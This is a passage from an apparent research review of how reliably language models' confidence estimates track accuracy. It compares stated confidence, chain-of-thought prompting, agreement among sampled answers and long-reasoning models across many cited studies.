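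Both early studies also tested prompts that target overconfidence more directly. One such prompt asks the model for several guesses and the probability that each is correct. Tian and colleagues based the idea on the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives to their first answer. With four guesses, GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ was 0.065, compared with 0.234 for a single guess and 0.323 for two turns with reasoning.

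Better calibration did not always come with better ranking of answers by confidence. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's ECE almost halved when it gave four guesses instead of one, but the area under its curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered fell from 0.545 to 0.455. On the other two datasets, the area rose slightly.

Xiong and colleagues compared the same kind of prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt on their five tests. The next table shows the averages for GPT-3.5, with a range where the paper gives two different figures.

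| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 51 | 0.41 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Chain of thought | 67 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Confidence for each step | 64 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Several guesses | 45 | 0.18–0.25 | 0.65–0.66 |

The model was less confident when asked for several guesses than when it used a chain of thought. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an average confidence of at most 63% to 70% for several guesses, depending on which figures are right, compared with about 91% for a chain of thought. Asking for several guesses also made the model better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 on business ethics, compared with 0.56 after reasoning.

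Asking for several guesses improved calibration on arithmetic but made the answers much less accurate. The prompt forbids any other text, and GPT-3.5 solved only 23% of the GSM8K problems with it, compared with 80% after reasoning. On business ethics, the same prompt was better on all three measures.

The third prompt in the table keeps the reasoning but asks for a confidence in each step. Xiong and colleagues multiply these to get a confidence in the answer:

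$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

Multiplying the confidence stated for each step gives 77% for five steps at 95% and 60% for ten. The product is a sensible estimate only if each number is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, and if any mistake makes the answer wrong. Otherwise, an extra step that only checks the result will lower confidence when it should raise it.

The product did not improve average calibration. It lowered ECE on professional law from 0.37 to 0.27 but raised it on GSM8K from 0.10 to 0.22. AUROC improved by about 5 points on average, mainly because it rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on date understanding.

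Xiong and colleagues' self-probing prompt, which is given in a fresh session, also asks for brief reasoning before the number, but the model uses that reasoning to check a given answer, not to find one. This prompt had the most consistent advantage over the direct prompt for GPT-4, while the prompt asking for several guesses did best for GPT-3.5. No prompt was best on every test, and AUROC stayed fairly close to 0.5 for most of them. Measuring agreement among five responses improved discrimination far more than any change to the wording.

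*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that a model's check of its own answer is only sometimes useful, depending on the task, the model family, the prompt's wording and the comparison method. Simple measures based on token probabilities sometimes did better. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, switching between two wordings could change the outcome.

### Later tests of the step-by-step instruction

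Some researchers stopped using reasoning to elicit stated confidence. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) kept a prompt with one guess and no chain of thought because it was competitive with more complex prompts in many comparisons. Other researchers tested the chain-of-thought instruction again, often with models that accept images as well as text.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested models on questions about X-rays and other medical images. They averaged results over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured calibration using bins with equal numbers of answers. A chain of thought improved calibration little or not at all. Most other prompt changes did not help either, and several made calibration worse.

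Asking for several guesses was again a partial exception. It lowered the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from about 0.42 to 0.36, still a wide gap between confidence and accuracy. Reasoning also used the most tokens. On questions with a fixed set of answers, a response with reasoning and a confidence score took about 138 tokens, compared with 92 for several guesses and 26 for the direct version.

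Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, found clearer benefits for one model. Three models that read images answered questions and added the word "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. The reasoning prompt differed only by the sentence "Analyse step by step." The main score, alignment, is the share of questions on which the model was either certain and right or uncertain and wrong.

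Alignment depends heavily on accuracy. On Dyn-VQA, a set of hard questions that need outside knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right only 21% of the time with reasoning. A model with that accuracy that always wrote "uncertain" would have an alignment of 79%, while Qwen's was 78%. It is more informative to see how often "certain" accompanied right and wrong answers, which the published rates allow one to calculate:

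| Test, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | "Certain" on right answers | "Certain" on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dyn-VQA | 45% → 63% | 17% → 18% |
| Visual7W (basic questions about images) | 79% → 73% | 58% → 51% |
| MMMU Pro (expert questions) | 71% → 82% | 69% → 58% |

With the direct prompt, the word "certain" was almost no guide to whether an answer on MMMU Pro was correct, but with reasoning it became moderately useful. It also became more informative on Dyn-VQA, while on Visual7W the model used it less often but no more selectively. Reasoning can therefore help stated confidence separate correct answers from incorrect ones, contrary to what the averages for GPT-3.5 suggest. Part of the change may come from the answers themselves, since accuracy on MMMU Pro rose from 46% to 64% and the set of wrong answers also changed.

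DeepSeek-VL2's alignment on Visual7W also rose, from 28% to 55%, but the gain is doubtful because its direct results look faulty. In those results, it wrote "certain" on 14% of its right answers and 69% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy was 18%, compared with 48% when the prompt asked for an answer alone. Asking for an answer and a confidence level together probably disrupted its answers. The third model, LLaVA-1.5, largely ignored the instruction to reason, and its alignment changed by no more than two points.

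Ding and colleagues also tested text-only versions of the Dyn-VQA questions on the models' text-only counterparts. For Qwen2.5, reasoning raised accuracy only from 28.5% to 29.4%, but the model labelled more of its answers "certain", both right and wrong. Confident wrong answers rose from 10% to 30% of all questions. Answers labelled "certain" were right 53% of the time without reasoning and 45% with it. "Uncertain" became a better warning, however, because only 10% of the answers with that label were right, down from 22%.

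The other two text-only models were overconfident with either prompt. DeepSeek's confident mistakes fell only from 64% to 62% of all questions, although its accuracy rose by 7 points. Vicuna's fell from 85% to 69% as its accuracy rose by 6 points. These gains were modest, and both models still wrote "certain" next to most of their wrong answers.

### When the model states its confidence

The timing of the request for confidence can matter as much as the reasoning. Ding and colleagues also used a two-turn version, in which the model answered first and judged its answer afterwards. On Dyn-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL's confident mistakes rose from 14% of all questions with one turn to 67% with two. They rose from 33% to 43% on Visual7W and hardly changed on MMMU Pro. Tian and colleagues had also found that GPT-3.5 was worse calibrated when it stated a single number in a second turn.

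Ding and colleagues suggest that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence that it knows the subject. This agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a visible first answer raises confidence without adding information. A two-turn prompt also changes the wording of the request, so the visible answer may not be the only cause.

Adding "Analyse step by step" to the second turn isolates the effect of reasoning on confidence, because the answer is already fixed. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's alignment on Dyn-VQA from 33% to 64%. The model wrote "certain" less often, mostly on its wrong answers, where the rate fell from 83% to 40%, compared with a fall from 99% to 83% on its right ones. But this was the only large gain in nine combinations of model and test. In seven of the others, alignment changed by less than 4 points, and for LLaVA-1.5 on Dyn-VQA it fell by 10.

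A model can also state its confidence before it attempts the question, which gives the question-level estimate that Finlay and colleagues define. A number stated after the answer should be more accurate, since the model can use its working. If both numbers refer to the same answer, higher answer accuracy cannot explain a difference between them.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested commercial and open models, using 1,800 samples for each subject area. In nearly all settings, confidence stated after answering was better calibrated than confidence stated before, and it better predicted which answers were right. The improvement was usually modest and was largest in mathematics, where AUROC rose substantially. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could do better still, so the activations seem to contain information that the stated confidence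 leaves out.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a less consistent pattern in two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Confidence stated after solving was often a better guide to the models' answers than confidence stated before, but the reverse was true for Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems. Its ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. On trivia questions, the errors were smaller and the numbers changed less from before to after solving.

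## Agreement among several sampled chains of thought

Sampling several chains of thought shows whether they reach different answers, which confidence stated after a single chain cannot show. To raise accuracy, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which takes a vote among the chains' answers. Later studies tested how well an answer's share of the votes measures confidence.

### From votes to confidence

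The researcher samples K chains at a temperature above zero and extracts the answer from each. The most common answer becomes the model's answer, and its agreement, the share of chains that reach it, becomes the confidence:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \, \text{agreement}(a) \qquad\qquad \text{confidence} = \text{agreement}(\hat{a})$$

Wang and colleagues give the example of Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. When PaLM took the most probable token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. If five chains answered 25, 40, 25, 25 and 45, the vote would return 25 with a confidence of 3/5, or 0.6.

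The method assumes that correct chains tend to reach the same answer while mistaken chains reach different ones. On GSM8K, the share of agreeing chains was strongly correlated with accuracy, although Wang and colleagues did not calculate a calibration score. The assumption is weaker for yes-or-no questions, where all mistaken chains give the same answer. With five chains and two options, the winning share is always at least 0.6.

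Voting can also recover accuracy that a single chain loses. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with one chain and 88.4% with a vote over 40 chains. The direct-answer score did not involve voting, so the 88.4% also reflects far more computation.

### Five chains compared with one

Xiong and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's stated confidence after one chain of thought with the agreement among five chains, using the zero-shot instruction both times.

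| Test | ECE, one chain | ECE, five chains | AUROC, one chain | AUROC, five chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Professional law | 0.397 | 0.260 | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Date understanding | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA | 0.220 | 0.233 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Business ethics | 0.300 | 0.207 | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Mean | 0.250 | 0.187 | 0.564 | 0.730 |

On GSM8K, agreement among the samples separated right answers from wrong ones very well, while stated confidence barely did. Agreement hardly helped on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions. It improved both scores on professional law, but the ECE was still 0.26, which is too high to treat the confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

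The comparison changes both the number of chains and the kind of confidence, so it does not show what using five stated confidence numbers would have achieved. The prompt for several guesses, which uses less compute, did about as well on ECE, at 0.178, but its mean AUROC was only 0.652, so the main advantage of the five chains was in ranking answers.

Xiong and colleagues also tried changing the question between samples. Adding misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be ..." reduced ECE on law to 0.183 but gave a lower mean AUROC than plain repetition. Paraphrasing the question raised ECE on GSM8K to 0.352.

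### Why reasoning can improve the Brier score and worsen calibration

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) tested agreement on a larger scale in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*. They used eleven models and nine datasets covering mathematics, multi-step questions, planning and family relations. They sampled 40 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.4. Their prompts contained worked examples, so they did not test the zero-shot instruction.

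Agreement had a lower Brier score than the other ways of measuring confidence. For GPT-4, its score was 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two kinds of stated confidence. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, its score was 0.154, compared with 0.252 for the average token probability of the whole response. Instruction tuning made agreement less reliable, raising its score for Mistral-7B from 0.183 to 0.216.

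Lyu and colleagues also tried two other summaries of the votes, because agreement measures only the top answer's share. If one answer has 50% of the votes and another has 49%, agreement is 0.50. It is also 0.50 if the other half of the votes is spread evenly over nine answers. The gap between the top two answers is 0.01 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. This gap worked slightly better than agreement for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but agreement worked better for most of the open models.

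Writing out reasoning before the answer lowered the Brier scores of all the GPT models, the two larger LLaMA models and both Mistral models. It did not reliably help the smallest LLaMA model or the three Olmo models. Lyu and colleagues conclude that explanations make large models better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, found that reasoning worsened the calibration of agreement in mathematics.

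Both results can be true, because the Brier score also improves with accuracy and discrimination. If a model's direct answers have 30% agreement and are right 30% of the time, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21. If, with reasoning, the majority answer is always right but gets only 60% of the votes, the Brier score improves to 0.16 while ECE worsens to 0.40. Nakkiran and colleagues found this kind of underconfidence in pretrained models on GSM8K. They sampled at temperature 1. Lyu and colleagues used a lower temperature, which would have raised agreement and so hidden some underconfidence.

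In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, when instruction-tuned models reasoned before answering, agreement among their sampled answers was too low on GSM8K but too high on a set of mostly competition-level problems. A user therefore cannot correct the error by always adjusting agreement in the same direction.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation that agreement among a model's sampled answers is calibrated when the model can predict its own answers before it starts writing. They trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. On GSM8K, the models and response styles with the most predictable answers also had the best calibration. This is only a correlation, but it supports their explanation.

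### Vision-language models with and without reasoning

The clearest contrast between token probability and agreement comes from Welch and colleagues, who measured both on the same models with and without reasoning. They tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and two sizes of Qwen3-VL (8 and 32 billion parameters). Three of the four benchmarks cover outside knowledge (OK-VQA), mathematics with pictures (MathVista) and expert-level questions (MMMU-Pro). The fourth, Oxford-IIIT Pet, asks for the breed of a cat or dog and serves as a control, because reasoning should help little with recognizing a breed. They measured agreement across ten responses per question.

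Reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of answer-token probability in 13 of the 16 model-test pairs, but lowered the ECE of agreement among sampled answers in all 16. For InternVL3 on MathVista, the ECE of token probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200, while the ECE of agreement fell from 0.179 to 0.125.

In that case, the majority vote was right 66.0% of the time with and without reasoning, so higher accuracy does not explain the improvement. If InternVL3 was overconfident throughout, its average agreement fell from about 84% to 79%. On OK-VQA, its majority-vote accuracy dropped by 8 points but the ECE of agreement fell slightly, so average agreement must have dropped by about 10 points. Reasoning made the answers more varied, which brought agreement closer to accuracy.

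Welch and colleagues' main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It tracks how quickly the error rate falls as a user rejects the least confident answers. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means one no better than random. The table shows both measures for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the values for direct answering before each arrow and those for reasoning after it.

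| Test | ECE, token probability | ECE, agreement | Rejection ratio, token probability | Rejection ratio, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.061 → 0.170 | 0.143 → 0.103 | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 0.199 → 0.270 | 0.227 → 0.217 | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.485 → 0.525 | 0.528 → 0.336 | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 0.214 → 0.224 | 0.242 → 0.135 | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

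Reasoning made token probability a worse guide to errors on all four tests, but it made agreement a better guide on three of them. On the fourth, the pet test, reasoning worsened the ranking by agreement for all four models, possibly because all ten chains start from the same mistake about the animal. Welch and colleagues describe agreement as robust under reasoning, which is too strong for this kind of task.

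Reasoning had mixed effects when confidence was measured by the probability of "yes" as the model judged its own answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning raised this measure's rejection ratio from 0.473 to 0.557 on MathVista but lowered it from 0.709 to 0.314 on the pet test.

Welch and colleagues attribute the reduced reliability of token probabilities to implicit answer conditioning, in which a chain of thought makes its own conclusion easy to predict. They first ruled out length as the cause, since confidence was lower for longer chains. Answers that appeared more often in the chain had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers.

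They then hid every mention of the predicted answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, this raised the rejection ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers stayed the same, so a change in accuracy could not have caused the increase.

The explanation has weaker support in mathematics. On MathVista, hiding the answer raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, far below the 0.522 for direct answers. Hiding random tokens lowered it to −0.032, probably because the model needed the missing numbers to follow the calculation. Some of the damage on MathVista may come from chains that imply the answer without stating it. Hiding the stated answer cannot remove that effect.

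Agreement avoids the problem because each chain is generated without access to the others. A conclusion in the first chain makes that chain's answer more predictable but has no effect on the second chain's answer.

The better method still depends on whether reasoning makes the model more accurate. In 8 of the 16 pairs, the token probability of a direct answer had a lower ECE than agreement among ten reasoned answers. In those eight, reasoning raised the accuracy of a single answer by at most 2.4 points and often lowered it. In seven of the other eight, it raised accuracy by at least 4 points. Where reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, a direct answer with its token probability can use less compute and be better calibrated.

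### Mistakes that the chains share

A vote corrects a mistake only if most chains avoid it. If a question has two options and each of a model's chains has a 30% chance of reaching the right one, a majority of five is right only 16% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models in this way on most questions in a set of hard science problems. It also found that the models were as confident in the answers of dissenting chains as in those of agreeing ones, so token probabilities could not be used to tell which chains to trust.

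*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) gives examples of such shared mistakes. A Gemini model processed each video three times and often made the same mistake across runs, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots. A majority vote over the three runs scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary single call.

Reasoning itself can make mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can run with their reasoning mode on or off, so the weights stayed the same. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with n wrong answers, of which $n_a$ were the particular answer a, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

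$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n (n - 1)}$$

The chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched was higher with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and test. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. GPQA questions have three wrong options, so wrong answers spread evenly over them would match a third of the time.

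Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different sets of questions. When Althoubi compared only questions on which each mode made at least two mistakes, the chance of a match was still higher with reasoning in all nine usable comparisons.

Shared errors did not make voting useless overall, because reasoning also left fewer questions for voting to correct. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the responses were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Wrong answers became rarer, but those that remained were more likely to have high agreement. A user who checks only low-agreement answers would miss these high-agreement errors.

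Two studies that Althoubi cites show how unreliable agreement among responses can be as a sign of correctness. In a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, a detector based on disagreement among responses had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples. For errors that appeared in all fifteen samples, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. In a 2026 study by Ding, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA when more than 80% of its responses agreed. That figure is approximate because it comes from students' coursework that did not record the exact model versions. Shuffling the answer options also suggested that some of the agreement reflected a preference for certain positions in the list.

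More samples cannot solve this problem. If 90% of a model's chains lead to the same wrong answer, additional samples only make the estimate of that 90% more precise.

### The number of samples

Each additional chain takes as much computation as the first. In Welch and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 168 reasoning tokens per MathVista question, so ten responses took about 1,700 tokens, while a direct answer took one or two. The version trained to reason at length wrote about 1,370 tokens per response. A system can run the samples in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

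The benefit of each extra sample also shrinks. If a fraction p of all possible chains gives a certain answer, the typical error in estimating p from K samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

If a model gives the same answer in 70% of its chains, the standard error of the sampled agreement rate is about 0.20 with five chains and 0.10 with 20, so halving the error takes four times as many chains. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT-3.5 on three of four datasets. Three to five samples already gave much better confidence estimates than one, and the Brier score usually stopped improving after 15 to 20.

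*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared agreement with a different target, the model's expected accuracy on each question. Going from 5 to 20 samples usually lowered the Brier score, but for one model on one test the score rose from 0.127 to 0.141. Extra samples make the estimate of agreement more precise, but that does not help if agreement itself differs from accuracy.

Very small samples give coarse values, since with two chains the winning share can only be 0.5 or 1. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. In mathematics, agreement between two chains had an average AUROC of 0.706, about the same as stated confidence from one chain (0.713). Agreement among eight chains reached 0.794. Averaging agreement and stated confidence over just two chains gave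 0.842, and this combination also beat either signal alone from eight chains in science and the humanities. For long chains, asking the model to state its confidence as well is therefore a better use of computation than sampling many more responses.

### Temperature and matching answers

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero, every chain would be identical and agreement would be 100%, however often the model was wrong. For a one-token answer with two options, a probability of 0.70 at temperature 1 becomes 0.77 at 0.7 and 0.89 at 0.4. The effect on a whole chain is harder to predict, because the temperature applies to every token.

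A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before sampling. At 0.8, the model chooses only from the smallest set of tokens that together have at least 80% of the probability. If the model answers directly and gives one letter a probability of 0.8, that letter will appear in every sample, and agreement will be 100%. Welch and colleagues used this value for InternVL3 and the larger Qwen model, which may have inflated agreement among those models' direct answers and exaggerated the benefit of reasoning. Top-p cannot explain the whole result, because Qwen3-VL-8B was sampled at temperature 1 with top-p switched off and still improved on all four tests.

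Free-text answers add another source of error, and Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of answers. A program underestimates agreement if it fails to match two wordings of one answer, and overestimates it if it treats "Paris, Texas" and "Paris, France" as the same. Nakkiran and colleagues could use simple text matching for short mathematical answers, but they needed a second language model for most other responses, which adds computation and can make mistakes.

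Even multiple-choice answers need checking. One model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with only four options until Althoubi excluded responses that matched none of them.

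## Models trained to reason at length

An ordinary instruction-tuned model told to think step by step usually writes a short argument that leads straight to its answer. A model trained to reason at length also tries alternatives, checks its results and goes back to correct them, and it often writes phrases like "I think" or "maybe". Yoon and colleagues call this slow thinking and argue that it makes the model's stated confidence more accurate.

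Their example is a question about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, considered Solon, Cleisthenes and Pericles. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each token and asked for an answer and a confidence. The answer was always Cleisthenes, which is correct, but the confidence rose when the model wrote that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out.

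A long chain may therefore partly substitute for sampling several answers, by bringing up rival answers within one response. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) examines whether a model needs this kind of exploration to state its uncertainty reliably.

### Six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, and the other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

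Both groups received the same instruction to reason step by step, assess their confidence and state it. The study therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning, not reasoning with direct answering, so its main results cannot show whether a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt improves an ordinary model's confidence.

The table shows three of the pairs on the factual questions, with the ordinary model before each arrow and the reasoning model after it.

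| Pair | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Accuracy, NonambigQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
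| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models had a lower ECE even though they were less accurate, so higher accuracy cannot explain the results there. If every model was overconfident throughout, the reasoning models' average confidence was 7 to 13 points lower. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers a confidence of 85% or 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of values but seldom went below 55%.

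On the harder multiple-choice tests, the reasoning models were also more accurate, which makes ECE more difficult to interpret. On SuperGPQA's mathematics questions, R1-Distill-Qwen was 11 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-Instruct, and its ECE was 0.115 lower, almost the same amount. Accuracy plus ECE is about 71% for both models, so their average confidence may have been nearly the same.

On SuperGPQA's other questions, the same sum fell from 76% to 65%, which suggests that the reasoning model really was more cautious. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.537 compared with 0.522 for the ordinary model.

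### How firm the count of 33 out of 36 is

Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The three exceptions they name concern AUROC. Their full results contain a fourth, in which R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE (0.105) than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.094) on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro.

A more serious problem is that the main results for QwQ and for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on all six datasets. Two different models are unlikely to produce this, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake, and six of the 36 settings are in doubt. The figures more likely belong to QwQ, because they give an accuracy of 0.768 on TriviaQA, while Qwen3's thinking mode scored 0.742 in the study's two other tests of it.

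One of those tests required a phrase without a number, and its results for Qwen3 are distinct from those for QwQ. Switching Qwen3 from non-thinking to thinking mode lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. AUROC rose by about 0.11 on both. This is the study's cleanest comparison because both modes use the same weights and accuracy rose by less than 3 points.

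The three exceptions on AUROC come from multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues explain that ordinary models tended to give 95% confidence when their own result was among the options, and to pick the closest option with 85% confidence when it was not. The researchers consider this an unearned advantage, but a result that matches none of the options is good evidence of a mistake, and users benefit when the model's confidence reflects that evidence.

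The way the prompt asks for confidence also matters. When the models wrote a bare number such as 0.95 instead of choosing a confidence level, the reasoning models lost their advantage in ECE on NonambigQA. GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.306, compared with 0.217 for GLM-4, and two of the other three pairs were almost level. AUROC was still higher for the reasoning model in all four pairs, by 0.07 to 0.15. With bare numbers, long reasoning made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the numbers still did not reliably match the models' actual accuracy.

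Developers often recommend sampling for reasoning models, but the main experiments took the most probable token at every step. When Yoon and colleagues instead sampled R1-Distill-Qwen's responses at a temperature of 0.6, its ECE remained well below Qwen2.5-Instruct's. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.767 compared with 0.769 on TriviaQA and 0.716 compared with 0.720 on NonambigQA.

Yoon and colleagues also gave the ordinary models more elaborate prompts. Asking for four guesses raised the ECE of all four ordinary models on both factual datasets, which it had not done in Tian and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5. Asking the models to state their confidence after each of four steps usually lowered ECE a little. With that prompt, EXAONE-3.5 had an ECE of 0.269 on NonambigQA, slightly better than EXAONE-Deep's 0.288, but the reasoning models generally still had lower ECE.

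### Confidence as the reasoning unfolds

To see when the improvement occurs, Yoon and colleagues stopped the reasoning at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. They used the two factual datasets, where stopping early changes accuracy only slightly.

The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as the chain of thought continued. For R1-Distill-Qwen on TriviaQA, each additional tenth of the chain lowered ECE by about 0.007 and raised AUROC by about 0.008, while accuracy rose by only 0.003. Most of the ordinary models showed no significant trend. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best with no reasoning and had worsened by the end of the chain.

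The 0% point is close to direct answering, so this experiment is more relevant to the zero-shot prompt than the main comparison is. On factual questions, short reasoning did not make ordinary models' stated confidence more accurate and may have made it less so. Tian and colleagues also found little benefit from reasoning on such questions.

However, the reasoning models started from a low point. Without reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen had a Brier score of 0.206 on TriviaQA, worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.176 after short reasoning. With its full reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen scored 0.157. It was trained to reason before every answer, so removing the reasoning may have put it at an unusual disadvantage. Part of its improvement with further reasoning probably comes from undoing that disadvantage.

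### Alternatives, backtracking and hedging

Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains to find out which parts mattered. In one version, GPT-4.1 deleted or rephrased expressions of uncertainty. In another, it kept only the text that directly supported the final answer and cut the alternatives and the backtracking. R1-Distill-Qwen then read the edited chain and gave its answer and confidence.

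| Reasoning in the prompt | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of uncertainty | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

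With alternatives and backtracking edited out of its reasoning, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. Accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed, at 73.1% with the edited chains and 72.7% with the full ones, so the model must have become more confident in answers that were no better. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's confidence rises when the text before an answer supports it, since the editing removed everything that counted against the answer.

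Thinking explicitly about confidence made much less difference. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely did so unprompted, so in the main experiments the researchers inserted a sentence that made it assess its thinking. Leaving out that sentence raised ECE by 0.021 on TriviaQA and lowered it by 0.008 on NonambigQA.

Removing the expressions of uncertainty raised ECE but also AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model then almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65%, and its answers were mostly right at 95% and mostly wrong at 65%. Phrases such as "maybe" therefore seem to lower overall confidence without improving the ranking of answers.

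The edits overlap, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the alternatives alone. In one printed example, R1-Distill-Qwen is asked which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. In the full chain, the model suggests Denmark, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and ends fairly confident but not certain. The version without alternatives is much shorter, with only a few plain sentences linking the order to Denmark, and it has also lost the expressions of uncertainty.

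Both edited versions also seem to lack the confidence assessment, so the second row of the table is a fairer baseline than the first. Against that baseline, removing alternatives and backtracking raised ECE by about 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.15 on NonambigQA. AUROC fell by 0.029 on TriviaQA but rose by 0.010 on NonambigQA. For this model, these results are strong evidence that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, but weak evidence that it helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

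Ordinary models can learn to reason in this way from a few examples. Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models prompts containing three samples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning about other trivia questions. ECE and AUROC improved for all three models on both factual datasets. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

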